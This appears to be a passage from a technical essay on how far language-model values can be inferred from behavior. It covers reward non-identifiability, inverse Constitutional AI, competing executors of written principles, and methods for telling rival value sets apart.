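It follows that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong values.

Premise 1 is a way of describing agents, and a language model may contain nothing that corresponds to a separate planner and reward. In that case no planner-reward pair is the true one, which makes the problem of choosing between pairs worse.

Premise 2 is certain and almost trivial, because a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is will fit the behavior under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss. In comments published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, a reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially the same result in 2017. The reviewer considered the argument about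 simplicity the main contribution.

For premise 3, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given any pair that fits, a program can run its planner on its reward to get π, then build the rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair from π with a few more instructions. In a reasonable programming language, these three pairs are therefore more complex than the simplest fitting pair by at most a small constant. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the intended pair, (p, R), gives (−p, −R), which adds only two minus signs.

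A small constant can still matter because the usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every additional bit. A pair that is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. If the intended pair were the simplest, the prior could clearly favor it. The argument then depends on premise 4, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture.

They support the premise by pointing out that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive values from behavior. These points don't quite establish it, because an intricate planner-reward pair may still be the shortest way to generate intricate behavior. If the shortest program for π works by running the intended planner on the intended reward, then the three degenerate pairs must contain that program and will be slightly longer.

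The better argument for premise 4 is that the intended pair also specifies which actions are mistakes. The toy model's policy leaves four possibilities, since its action in each of the two situations may or may not be a mistake. Choosing among them takes two bits. For 1,000 situations it could take 1,000 bits, unless the mistakes follow a short rule that we can derive from the policy. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that an early version of the paper merely assumed that no such rule exists, but found the reply convincing. The assumption remains unproven, so the paper shows that simplicity doesn't guarantee that we find the intended values, but only makes it plausible that simplicity leads away from them.

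Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest even if the measure includes running time, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and rational in the rest.

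### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs, but people seem to share many of them. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. Almost everyone calls this a bias rather than a preference for paying amounts close to those digits.

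*Normative assumptions* suggests feelings of regret as one source of evidence about a person's values. If someone says "I shouldn't have done that", we infer that the action went against their values. But a language model's expression of regret is an output of the same policy that produces the rest of its behavior. Treating it as evidence requires us to also assume that the model's statements about its values are accurate.

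Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that his is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but we could tell which one Alice has from the algorithm she follows, as long as we interpret its variables correctly. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that searches an agent's code for a reward, a planner, and a guarantee that the agent acts by running the planner on the reward. By the post's own account, this program would find nothing in a human brain. It would probably also find nothing in a language model's weights, where no component is labeled as a reward.

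*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes observing agents on tasks whose rewards are already known and learning from these examples how behavior relates to reward. This replaces a guess about the decision rule with data. The method still assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes when it pursues unknown values. With language models, it also requires that the model adopt the reward written in its prompt, since otherwise the true reward is not known.

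### Estimating the decision rule of a language model

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat beliefs as the part of the decision rule that most needs measuring. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a test result exceeds a certain level. If it believes that patients at that level have a 20% chance of being ill, its choices imply that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. If it believes the chance is 50%, the same choices imply that both errors are equally bad.

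The team therefore asked four models for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision to diagnose, rule out or defer. They then fitted the penalties for each error. Only the ratios of the penalties are identifiable, because doubling every penalty and also doubling the randomness of the choices leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Combined with the stated probabilities, the fitted penalties matched the model's decision in 61% to 82% of cases. The penalties that models reported when asked matched it in only 24% to 60%, which is a reason to distrust self-reports as a normative assumption.

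Beliefs and costs were not independent, however. Putting a probability in the prompt changed the implied costs, even when the model had stated that same probability earlier. The researchers also predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it received the correct probabilities and kept its old costs. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 with costs fitted to the new decisions, but part of that rise is expected because those costs already reflect the decisions being evaluated. If better information changes a model's apparent values, values inferred under one prompt may not reliably predict its behavior under another.

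*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates values and the decision rule together. Language models play games in which helping a partner or the environment can lower their own payoff. The values are weights on the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The decision rule has parameters for randomness, short-sightedness, discounting of the future, repetition of earlier actions and lapses of attention.

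Different combinations of values and planning can produce the same choice. Suppose giving up a token lowers a model's payoff by 0.6 and raises its partner's by 0.8, and the partner copies the model's previous contribution. A selfish model that plans ahead will contribute, because it loses 0.6 now and gets 0.8 back in the next round. A short-sighted model will contribute if it puts more than 43% of its weight on the partner's payoff. The final round distinguishes them, because only the selfish planner stops contributing. Abels and colleagues create such contrasts by varying the length of the game, the payoffs and the partner's strategy, which they tell the model.

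Models fitted in one game helped predict play in the others, while values estimated from standard questionnaire-like choices did not consistently predict play. This is good evidence that the fitted values and rules capture something stable. But the method considers only a chosen family of decision rules, which excludes an agent that systematically favors the option it values least. That exclusion is a sensible normative assumption rather than something inferred from the data.

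*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that no such assumption is necessary when a model answers with a single token, because the softmax, the known formula that turns the model's token scores into probabilities, is also the standard economic model of noisy choice. The scores can then serve as utilities. The formula is exact, but it describes only the last step of the computation. If a model adds a point to whichever option is labeled "A", this method counts the point as part of the option's utility, although most people would call it a bias. The paper itself finds that choices depend on irrelevant features of the menu. Treating all scores as utilities resembles the rational pair in the toy example, where the reward favors whatever the model does.

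### What remains open when the rule is known

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that the reward can be deduced from the planner and the policy. This is only partly true in tasks with several steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards remain possible when the decision rule is known and data is unlimited.

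One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let γ be the discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later step. For a step from s to s′ by action a, the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. That remainder is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's decisions.

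For example, suppose an AI agent is writing a report that is either checked or unchecked. At each step it can check the report or add new, unchecked claims. R gives 1 for every step that ends with a checked report and 0 otherwise. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(unchecked) = 0 and Φ(checked) = −2:

| State | Action | R | R′ | Long-run value under R | Long-run value under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Check | 1 | −0.8 | 10 | 10 |
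| Unchecked | Add claims | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Checked | Check | 1 | 1.2 | 10 | 12 |
| Checked | Add claims | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The long-run value assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Checking is better by exactly 1 in both states under both rewards. An optimal agent always checks, and a noisy agent that follows the softmax rule with a precision of 1 checks 73% of the time. We cannot tell from either agent's behavior whether its reward is R or R′. Someone who read R′ as a list of values would conclude that the agent dislikes checking an unchecked report and likes adding unchecked claims. An agent that looked only one step ahead would act as that reading predicts, so if we replaced the planner, equivalent rewards would again lead to opposite recommendations.

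Language models trained on preferences have a similar ambiguity. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward function, but researchers can compute an implicit reward from how training changed the probability of each response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that this reward is determined only up to a term that depends on the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a medical question would not change the choice between them. Implicit rewards therefore cannot show whether a model's values give more weight to medical questions than to jokes.

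Another source of ambiguity is redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. Suppose a model's guesses are right half the time and admitting uncertainty has a reward of 0. Guessing is worth 0 on average whether a right guess gets +1 and a wrong one −1, or the reverse.

Skalse and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity depends on the kind of data:

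| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choice probabilities of a noisy agent following the softmax rule | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of behavior | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to unreachable steps |
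| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Positive rescaling and changes to impossible steps, plus other order-preserving changes in some environments |
| Error-free comparisons of whole sequences | At least positive rescaling, shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to unreachable steps |

In the report example, comparing fragments would distinguish R from R′, since R ranks checking an unchecked report above adding claims and R′ ranks it below, but comparing whole sequences that start from an unchecked report would not. Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. If a judge makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the error rate shows how large the difference is. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and a known strength, which is unlikely with real judges.

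### When the ambiguity does harm

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a particular use if every reward function consistent with the data gives the same result. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these data are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment where researchers collected them. But even error-free comparisons can be insufficient when outcomes are uncertain. If they show only that a right guess is better than admitting uncertainty, which is better than a wrong guess, the rewards could be 1, 0 and −1 or 1, 0 and −10. With a 60% chance of being right, guessing has an expected reward of 0.2 in the first case and −3.4 in the second, so it is better than admitting uncertainty only in the first.

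In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of test to a language model they had trained to write less toxic text. They infer a probability distribution over rewards from pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original. Training the original model on the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward. This supports using the inferred reward to reduce toxicity, but any other reward with the same effect in training would also pass the test.

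They also report that the distribution narrows as data accumulate, and interpret this as a reduction in non-identifiability. Their method may overstate the reduction, because it fixes the choice rule in advance and treats the weights of different features as independent. For example, if two features always change by the same amount, the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, the variance of their difference should stay at 2 however much data is collected. With data 100 times as informative about each weight as the prior, the independence approximation would shrink it to about 0.02.

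Redistribution becomes harmful when the environment changes. If the model's guesses are right only 10% of the time on harder questions, guessing is worth −0.8 under the reward that favors right guesses and +0.8 under the one that favors wrong guesses. A rational agent would admit uncertainty under the first reward and guess under the second, although both rewards fit the earlier behavior perfectly. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever outcome probabilities change, redistribution can give an action any average reward in the new environment. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

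Observing behavior in several environments can remove this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments are varied enough, the inferred reward is guaranteed to work in a new environment, even if the reward is not fully identified. In the example, we could also test the model on easy questions, where 90% of its guesses are right. Guessing would then be worth 0.8 under one reward and −0.8 under the other, so we could infer which reward a rational model has from its choices. We would still need to know the decision rule, because an anti-rational model whose reward favored wrong guesses would make the same choices in every environment as a rational model whose reward favored right ones.

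## Different written constitutions that explain the same choices

Researchers have found quite different lists of written principles that explain the same choices about equally well, and a list explains choices only together with a decision rule. Written principles still seem less ambiguous than dimensions or reward functions. Unlike a factor, which has no meaning until someone names it, the sentence "prefer the response that admits uncertainty" already has one, and nobody can rotate it into "prefer the response that avoids harm".

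### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles. Their method (ICAI) begins with a dataset of choices between pairs of responses and looks for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct those choices. Let p_o be the original choices and p_M(c) the choices that model M makes when its prompt contains the constitution c. The goal is to find

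the c with at most n principles that maximizes agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices coincide. ICAI looks for such a list in five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair of responses and the choice between them, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar proposals.
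3. The algorithm keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for one of the responses or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to reconstruct the choices. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

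Unlike STaPLe, ICAI is not a form of EM. It has no hidden variable for each example and goes through the steps only once. But the same ambiguity arises, because two lists that lead M to the same choices get the same score.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this. They call a constitution a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data and compare the problem to the statistician Leo Breiman's Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well. A principle that reconstructs people's choices may therefore not be one they used. Findeis and colleagues argue that it can still serve as a warning. If "prefer the longer response" fits the labels, a model trained on them may learn to write long responses, whether or not any annotator wanted that. But a constitution without harmful principles doesn't show that the dataset is free of harmful biases, since the constitution can leave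 them out.

### Discoverers, annotators and executors

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs in this process. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator applies each principle to each pair of responses and votes for A, for B or for "not applicable". An executor then turns the constitution into a choice. In ICAI the executor is a language model that reads the whole list, so its choice depends on how it weighs the principles and resolves conflicts between them. Simpler executors use the annotator's votes. A majority vote picks the response with more votes, and a priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training data.

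The team used three datasets: AlpacaEval, which covers general instructions, Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers, and PRISM, which includes conversations about values and controversial topics. They tried six model stacks on each dataset, built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. An algorithm built each constitution by adding 30 principles one at a time to make majority voting as accurate as possible on the training data. The team then tested the constitutions on held-out comparisons, 128 for AlpacaEval and 400 for each of the other two datasets.

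### Two lists with the same accuracy

The DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini stacks reconstructed 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out choices on PRISM, but their constitutions have little in common. DeepSeek's principles include expressing understanding of the user's concern, focusing on relationships and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to elaborate, giving practical advice on managing cash flow and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. Clifford and colleagues conclude that predictive performance does not uniquely identify a constitution.

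Some of the contrast may be superficial. DeepSeek's list includes "more detailed meal descriptions" and GPT-4o-mini's includes "more detailed cleaning steps", and both could be instances of a general preference for detail. The researchers also picked this pair because the accuracies matched, but this is less of a concern because all six stacks scored between 65.7% and 70.3% on PRISM. With 400 comparisons, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so six equally accurate constitutions could easily have scores this far apart.

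A more serious problem is that the rest of the pipeline changed along with the constitution, so a different model applied each one. With majority voting, DeepSeek's constitution scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's 60.8%. With a decision tree, the scores were 64.0% and 52.2%, a gap too large to be due to chance. The two constitutions tie only when each one's own language model applies it.

Equal accuracy is also much weaker than observational equivalence. Two lists that are each wrong about 34% of the time could agree almost always if they err on the same comparisons, or only about 32% of the time if they err on entirely different ones. Clifford and colleagues don't report how often these two lists agreed.

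The study includes no executor without a constitution, so it is also unclear how much either list contributed. If an executor's choices did not depend on its constitution, every constitution would be equally accurate. Findeis and colleagues did test GPT-4o without a constitution, on AlpacaEval with all the labels reversed. Asked only to pick the better response, it matched 27% of the reversed labels in a small test and 34% in a larger one, so it must have matched about 73% and 66% of the original labels.

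Clifford and colleagues also compared their own selection of principles for majority voting with ICAI's ranking by correct minus incorrect votes within each stack. This comparison gives cleaner evidence because the models stay the same. With a language model as executor, the resulting constitutions had average accuracies of 64.5% and 64.1%. In a printed example from AlpacaEval, only three of the first ten principles are the same in both lists. One list has "includes character development and progression" where the other has "is scientifically accurate".

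The evidence therefore shows practical rather than structural non-identifiability, since no theorem implies that more data would fail to single out one list. But the amount of data needed could be very large. If two lists gave different answers to 30% of comparisons and their true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, it would take more than 130,000 comparisons for the difference to reach two standard errors. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations. A few dozen comparisons would show that the lists make different predictions, but not which list is more accurate.

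Both lists may also be poor summaries, since their accuracy is only 66%. As a rough comparison, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes seven preference datasets, including PRISM and Chatbot Arena, using up to 32 readable features each, such as "uses emojis". On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model not restricted to readable features averaged 0.766. People's choices are noisy, so even a good explanation would score well below 1, but the readable features still missed about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Two constitutions with similar gaps could tie because each captures a different part of the preferences. Neither would then be a complete explanation, and a combined list might predict choices better than either.

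### One list, several executors

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives an example of how the same principles can lead to different choices. A user feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks a chatbot why. The principles are to be accurate, refer to experts and reduce the patient's anxiety. Response A correctly lists the possible causes, including some alarming ones, while response B gently recommends seeing a doctor. Accuracy favors A and the other two principles favor B, so a majority vote picks B, but a priority vote that puts accuracy first picks A. The executor, which applies the principles, has the same role as the planner that turns a reward into behavior.

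In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, the language-model executor and the majority vote made the same choice in 73.4% of test comparisons, averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset and stack. The language model was more accurate on average (64.5% versus 60.7%). This implies that when the two disagreed, the language model matched the human choice 57% of the time and the majority vote matched it 43% of the time, so the disagreements were not simply mistakes by the majority vote.

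This comparison mixes two causes of disagreement, because the language model reads the principles itself while the majority vote relies on the annotator's reading. Majority and priority voting use the same votes, so comparing them isolates the effect of the rule for combining votes. They agreed 83.4% of the time, so changing only that rule changed about one choice in six.

A language model can also make choices that its list of principles hardly supports. In DeepSeek's constitution for AlpacaEval, at least half of the 30 principles applied to none of the 128 test comparisons, according to the annotator. Majority voting with this list was right 61.7% of the time, but the language-model executor was right 68.0%. The executor must have applied some principles to cases where the annotator found them irrelevant, or filled the gaps with its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues argue that in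 such cases part of an executor's accuracy comes from its implicit policy, and that researchers should evaluate the constitution and the executor as one system.

Some models can't follow a constitution that conflicts with their own preferences. In the experiment with reversed labels, Findeis and colleagues gave the same constitutions to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance.

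### One sentence, several readings

Models can also disagree about what a single principle implies. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply them. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. A single model that applied the principles twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

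*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) offers a way to interpret this gap. It measures a rule's ambiguity by how much readers disagree about applying it to particular cases, then splits that disagreement into a part from readers who are themselves undecided and a part from differences between readers. Here, two models disagreed on 27.8% of votes and one model disagreed with itself on 19.5%. The remaining 8.3 points, about 30% of the disagreement, come from differences between models, so most of the disagreement would occur even if everyone used the same model.

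The instructions probably caused some of the disagreement. Annotators had to choose the better fit when uncertain and could abstain only if a principle truly could not apply, so many votes may have been close to random. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered the average agreement. The other five models agreed with each other about 75% of the time, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed 79.9% of the time, nearly as often as a typical model agreed with itself. More capable models may therefore share more of their readings.

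He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, found similar problems with rules people had written. They adapted 56 rules from a constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude, and asked five models whether real chatbot responses complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the cases. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. Unanimity is a demanding standard, though. Five models that each independently departed from a shared reading 15% of the time would all agree in only 44% of cases.

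### Rewriting the principles

Clifford and colleagues tried to reduce these disagreements with a refined method, ICAI+. It tests each proposed principle on a sample of up to 100 comparisons and discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle's accuracy is mediocre, typically between 55% and 65%, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of its successes and failures. The new versions often contain exceptions. Under one, the executor should select the response with "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

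With these principles, agreement between the language-model executor and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%. A simple, transparent rule can therefore do almost as well as a language model if the principles are good enough.

The higher agreement could come from ICAI+ principles applying more often rather than from clearer wording. In DeepSeek's list for Chatbot Arena, the average principle applied to 25% of test comparisons before refinement and 55% after. More votes mean fewer ties, which the majority vote breaks by choosing response A. Clearer wording should also have helped different models read the principles the same way, but their agreement on votes barely changed, from 72.2% to 73.0%, and their agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%.

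Rewriting can also reduce disagreement by changing what a rule means. He et al. had a language model revise the rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Under the new version, a response must "not promote or condone" them. Disagreement between interpretations fell from 0.265 to 0.027, where 0 is unanimity. But a response that doesn't mention these topics, such as a soup recipe, complies with the new rule and arguably violates the old one. If the original list of rules was meant to describe someone's values, a clearer list might describe different values.

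### What the words leave open

A sentence gives a value a name and a rough meaning. Models agree on how to apply it much more often than the 50% expected by chance, and Findeis and colleagues found that two Claude models could use a constitution written by GPT-4o, though less successfully than GPT-4o itself. This is an advantage over an unnamed axis, but it leaves open each principle's weight, scope, overlap with other principles and order of priority. The medical example showed the effect that changing the order of priority can have.

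Weights can be impossible to recover even from unlimited data. Suppose an executor adds up weighted votes on honesty, harm avoidance and privacy, and every principle applies to every comparison. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, any two principles outweigh the third, so the executor always sides with the majority. Weights of 3, 4 and 5 give the same choices, as do equal weights, so nobody could tell from these choices whether honesty or privacy matters more. As with rewards, noise of a known form would help reveal the weights.

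A principle that describes a pattern correctly but suggests the wrong reason for it may be applied to the wrong cases. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to choose responses that emphasized environmental sustainability. "Avoid environmentalism" would fit these choices, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. "Avoid irrelevant topics" would fit too, and the two principles would lead to different choices only on prompts where sustainability matters. A dataset also can't distinguish between principles about a quality that never differs within its pairs of responses. If both responses in every pair are equally honest, "prefer honesty" and "prefer dishonesty" fit equally well.

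Overlapping principles can give a value hidden extra weight. Under majority voting, a list that contains both "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary words" gives brevity two votes, so removing the second principle could change the choices even though it might look redundant. Findeis and colleagues found some signs that repetition also affects language models that apply a constitution. When they left near-duplicates in the constitutions for the reversed AlpacaEval labels, agreement rose from 66.4% to 70.0%, though the results varied too much between runs to be sure of the effect.

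### How far the comparison with rotation goes

Sentences behave exactly like rotated axes if the annotator gives graded scores and the executor adds them up. Let h be response A's advantage over B in honesty and a its advantage in harm avoidance. An executor that uses the total 3h + a gives honesty three times the weight of harm avoidance. We can rewrite this total as 2(h + a) + (h − a), which corresponds to a constitution with the principles "be conscientious overall", with weight 2, and "favor candor over caution", with weight 1. Both constitutions lead to the same choices.

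With simple votes, changing the principles usually means changing the executor too. Suppose that A and B always differ in both honesty and harm avoidance, and by the same amount. The table shows which response each principle favors:

| Honesty | Harm avoidance | Conscientious overall | Candor over caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Not applicable |
| A | B | Not applicable | A |
| B | A | Not applicable | B |
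| B | B | B | Not applicable |

A majority vote on the last two principles always picks the more honest response. So does a priority vote on the first two that puts honesty first. The two constitutions share no principle, but with these executors they explain every choice equally well. The one with the priority vote appears to rank honesty above safety, while the one with the majority vote appears to combine general conscientiousness with a taste for candor. If both used a majority vote, their results would differ, because the votes for honesty and harm avoidance would tie in the two middle rows.

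The analogy fails in two other ways. Rotations form a known family, so statisticians can describe every equivalent solution and count the assumptions needed to choose one, but nobody has a similar description of the constitutions equivalent to a given one. Also, the constitutions in published examples match only approximately.

Rotated axes also make the same prediction about every possible observation, whereas two written constitutions that fit the same data can disagree about new cases. Suppose response A is slightly less honest than B but much safer. The priority vote still picks B because it is more honest. Under the other constitution, A is more conscientious overall and B is more candid, so the majority vote ties and the rule for ties picks A. A single pair of responses can therefore distinguish two constitutions that agreed on every earlier choice, as long as the executors stay fixed.

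## Evidence that can tell rival value sets apart

Two constitutions can predict a dataset equally well, and so can two sets of value dimensions or two reward functions. A skeptic could argue from this that we can never say what a language model's values are:

1. Several different value sets fit the model's behavior equally well.
2. Nothing except fit could favor one of them over the others.
3. We may call a value set the model's own only if something favors it over its rivals.

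Therefore, we may not call any value set the model's own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to challenge.

### Searching for prompts that separate the rivals

Two value sets can fit equally well on every possible prompt or only on the prompts researchers sampled. Rotated axes fit equally well on every possible prompt, but Clifford and colleagues compared their two equally accurate constitutions on only 400 pairs of responses.

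Such constitutions probably disagree somewhere, and researchers can look for the disagreement before they put any more questions to the model:

1. Combine each value set with a fixed decision rule, so that it predicts a choice for any prompt.
2. Collect thousands of candidate prompts and compute both predictions for each.
3. Keep the prompts on which the predictions differ most, and give only those to the model.

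Suppose a model's choices between pairs of responses fit "prefer the response that admits uncertainty" and "prefer the shorter response" equally well, because the response that admits uncertainty is nearly always shorter. Suppose also that the two principles disagree on 1% of prompts. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. A pool of 10,000 candidate prompts would contain about 100 of them, such as a question with a one-word confident answer and a paragraph-long uncertain one.

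Suppose also that the model picks the response its true principle favors 80% of the time. On a prompt where the principles disagree, each answer multiplies the odds between them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, in favor of the principle that predicted it. If the model admits uncertainty on eight of ten such prompts, the odds for candor over brevity rise by a factor of 4⁸/4² = 4,096. Moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes about 8 selected prompts on average, or about 830 random ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tests how well language models work out hidden programs and equations, using a similar contrast between random examples alone and random examples plus queries the models choose.

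The search can also show that both principles are wrong. If the model admits uncertainty on only half of the selected prompts, neither principle describes it well, although both fitted the original data. The decision rule must stay fixed during the test. Otherwise, someone defending the brevity principle could say that the model gives length less weight when a question is difficult, and the two accounts might fit equally well again. That revision is legitimate if it makes new predictions, which researchers can test in the same way.

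Prompts written to separate two value sets are often strange, and a model may treat them differently from ordinary requests. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking prompts from records of real use. If both value sets predict the same responses to 10,000 prompts drawn at random from such records, researchers can be 95% confident that the two predict different responses to fewer than 0.03% of similar prompts. The predictions could still differ in rare, high-stakes situations.

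### Realism and instrumentalism about latent variables

Sometimes no possible behavior would distinguish between rival value sets. The conclusion to draw then depends on what a latent variable is, which psychometricians and philosophers dispute. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) defends realism, the view that a latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. Instrumentalists regard latent variables as tools for predicting or summarizing data.

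The main argument for realism is that researchers can be mistaken about a latent variable. If a test ranks language model A above model B in honesty, the ranking can be wrong only if there is a true order. Borsboom and colleagues also reject the view that a latent variable is just a weighted sum of answers. On that view, every set of prompts would define its own kind of honesty, and it would make no sense to ask whether two sets measure the same thing.

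Realists still need more than a good fit to conclude that a latent variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit a standard model of ability perfectly. They also note that five continuous factors and six distinct types can produce the same averages and covariances. So, judging by covariances alone, the five value dimensions that Ye and colleagues reported could be six kinds of subject. Borsboom (2006) adds that a principal component, like a total score, cannot cause the scores it summarizes. Ye and colleagues obtained their factors by PCA, so a realist would want a different statistical model before saying that Social Responsibility explains a language model's advice.

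In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson argues that researchers need only believe that a latent variable model is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with the observations, not that it is true. Data often support two incompatible models, and if that support justified believing each of them, we would be justified in believing a contradiction. Peterson's example is a questionnaire about psychological needs at work, in which a twelve-question model and a six-question model both fit well (CFIs of 0.946 and 0.998). Peterson would choose between them on practical grounds, such as the length of the questionnaire and whether the model has held up in other data.

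The example is weaker than the general argument. If the twelve-question model is true, the six-question model is true as well, because dropping questions does not change how the remaining ones relate to the factors. The two conflict only if the questions define the factors, which a realist denies. If they did conflict, a realist could still give each model a probability of one half.

If no possible behavior separates two value sets, a realist can say that one of them is right and that we need another kind of evidence to identify it, perhaps from inside the model. An instrumentalist can say that the two sets are equivalent descriptions for predicting behavior, so there is no fact about which one the model really has. On either view, we can't use behavior to choose between the sets, but we can still assert whatever they have in common, such as the predictions that every rotation shares. The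 skeptical argument therefore rules out only claims on which the sets differ.

Instrumentalists also have to specify what they will use inferred values for. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pairs predict the present agent equally well, but they are not equally useful for designing a better one.

### Comparing many runs

Repeated EM runs can reveal that a solution is not unique, as they did for the judge. Researchers have to align the runs before comparing them, because relabeled or rotated copies of one solution look different. For hidden types, they can try every numbering and keep the one that best matches the types' answer rates across runs. For dimensions, they can use a Procrustes rotation, the orthogonal matrix T that brings Λ₂T as close as possible to Λ₁. If the singular value decomposition of Λ₂ᵀΛ₁ is UDVᵀ, then T = UVᵀ.

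Suppose one run on the six behaviors ends with honesty and harm avoidance, and another ends with general conscientiousness and candor versus caution. The two runs found the same space, since their congruence is 1 after the Procrustes rotation. Matching the dimensions one to one without rotation gives a congruence of only 0.71, which could be mistaken for a failure to replicate. The agreement after rotation doesn't support either set of names, and a study that reports only the aligned figure leaves out how much its names depend on the starting point.

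Comparing the wording of two lists of principles can mislead, because the lists can express the same standards in different words, or share many words and lead to different choices. A better test is to give both lists to the same executor and count how often it makes the same choice under each. Ramji and colleagues could use this test to measure how often the constitutions from two STaPLe runs on the same model lead to the same choices.

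Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If 5% of starting points lead to a second solution, 20 random starts will all miss it 36% of the time. The starting points also have to differ enough from one another, or all the runs may end at the same point on a ridge.

### Checking the rank of the Jacobian

For models with numerical parameters, researchers can detect a ridge without repeated runs by using the Jacobian, a table with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each parameter. Each entry shows how much a small change in the parameter changes the prediction for that quantity. *Zero-group-velocity modes in textured steel plates* (2026), which applies the test to the stiffness of steel, explains how to read the table. If no column is a combination of the others, the table has full column rank and all the parameters are locally identifiable. Otherwise, some combinations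 of small parameter changes leave every prediction unchanged, and these combinations form the null space.

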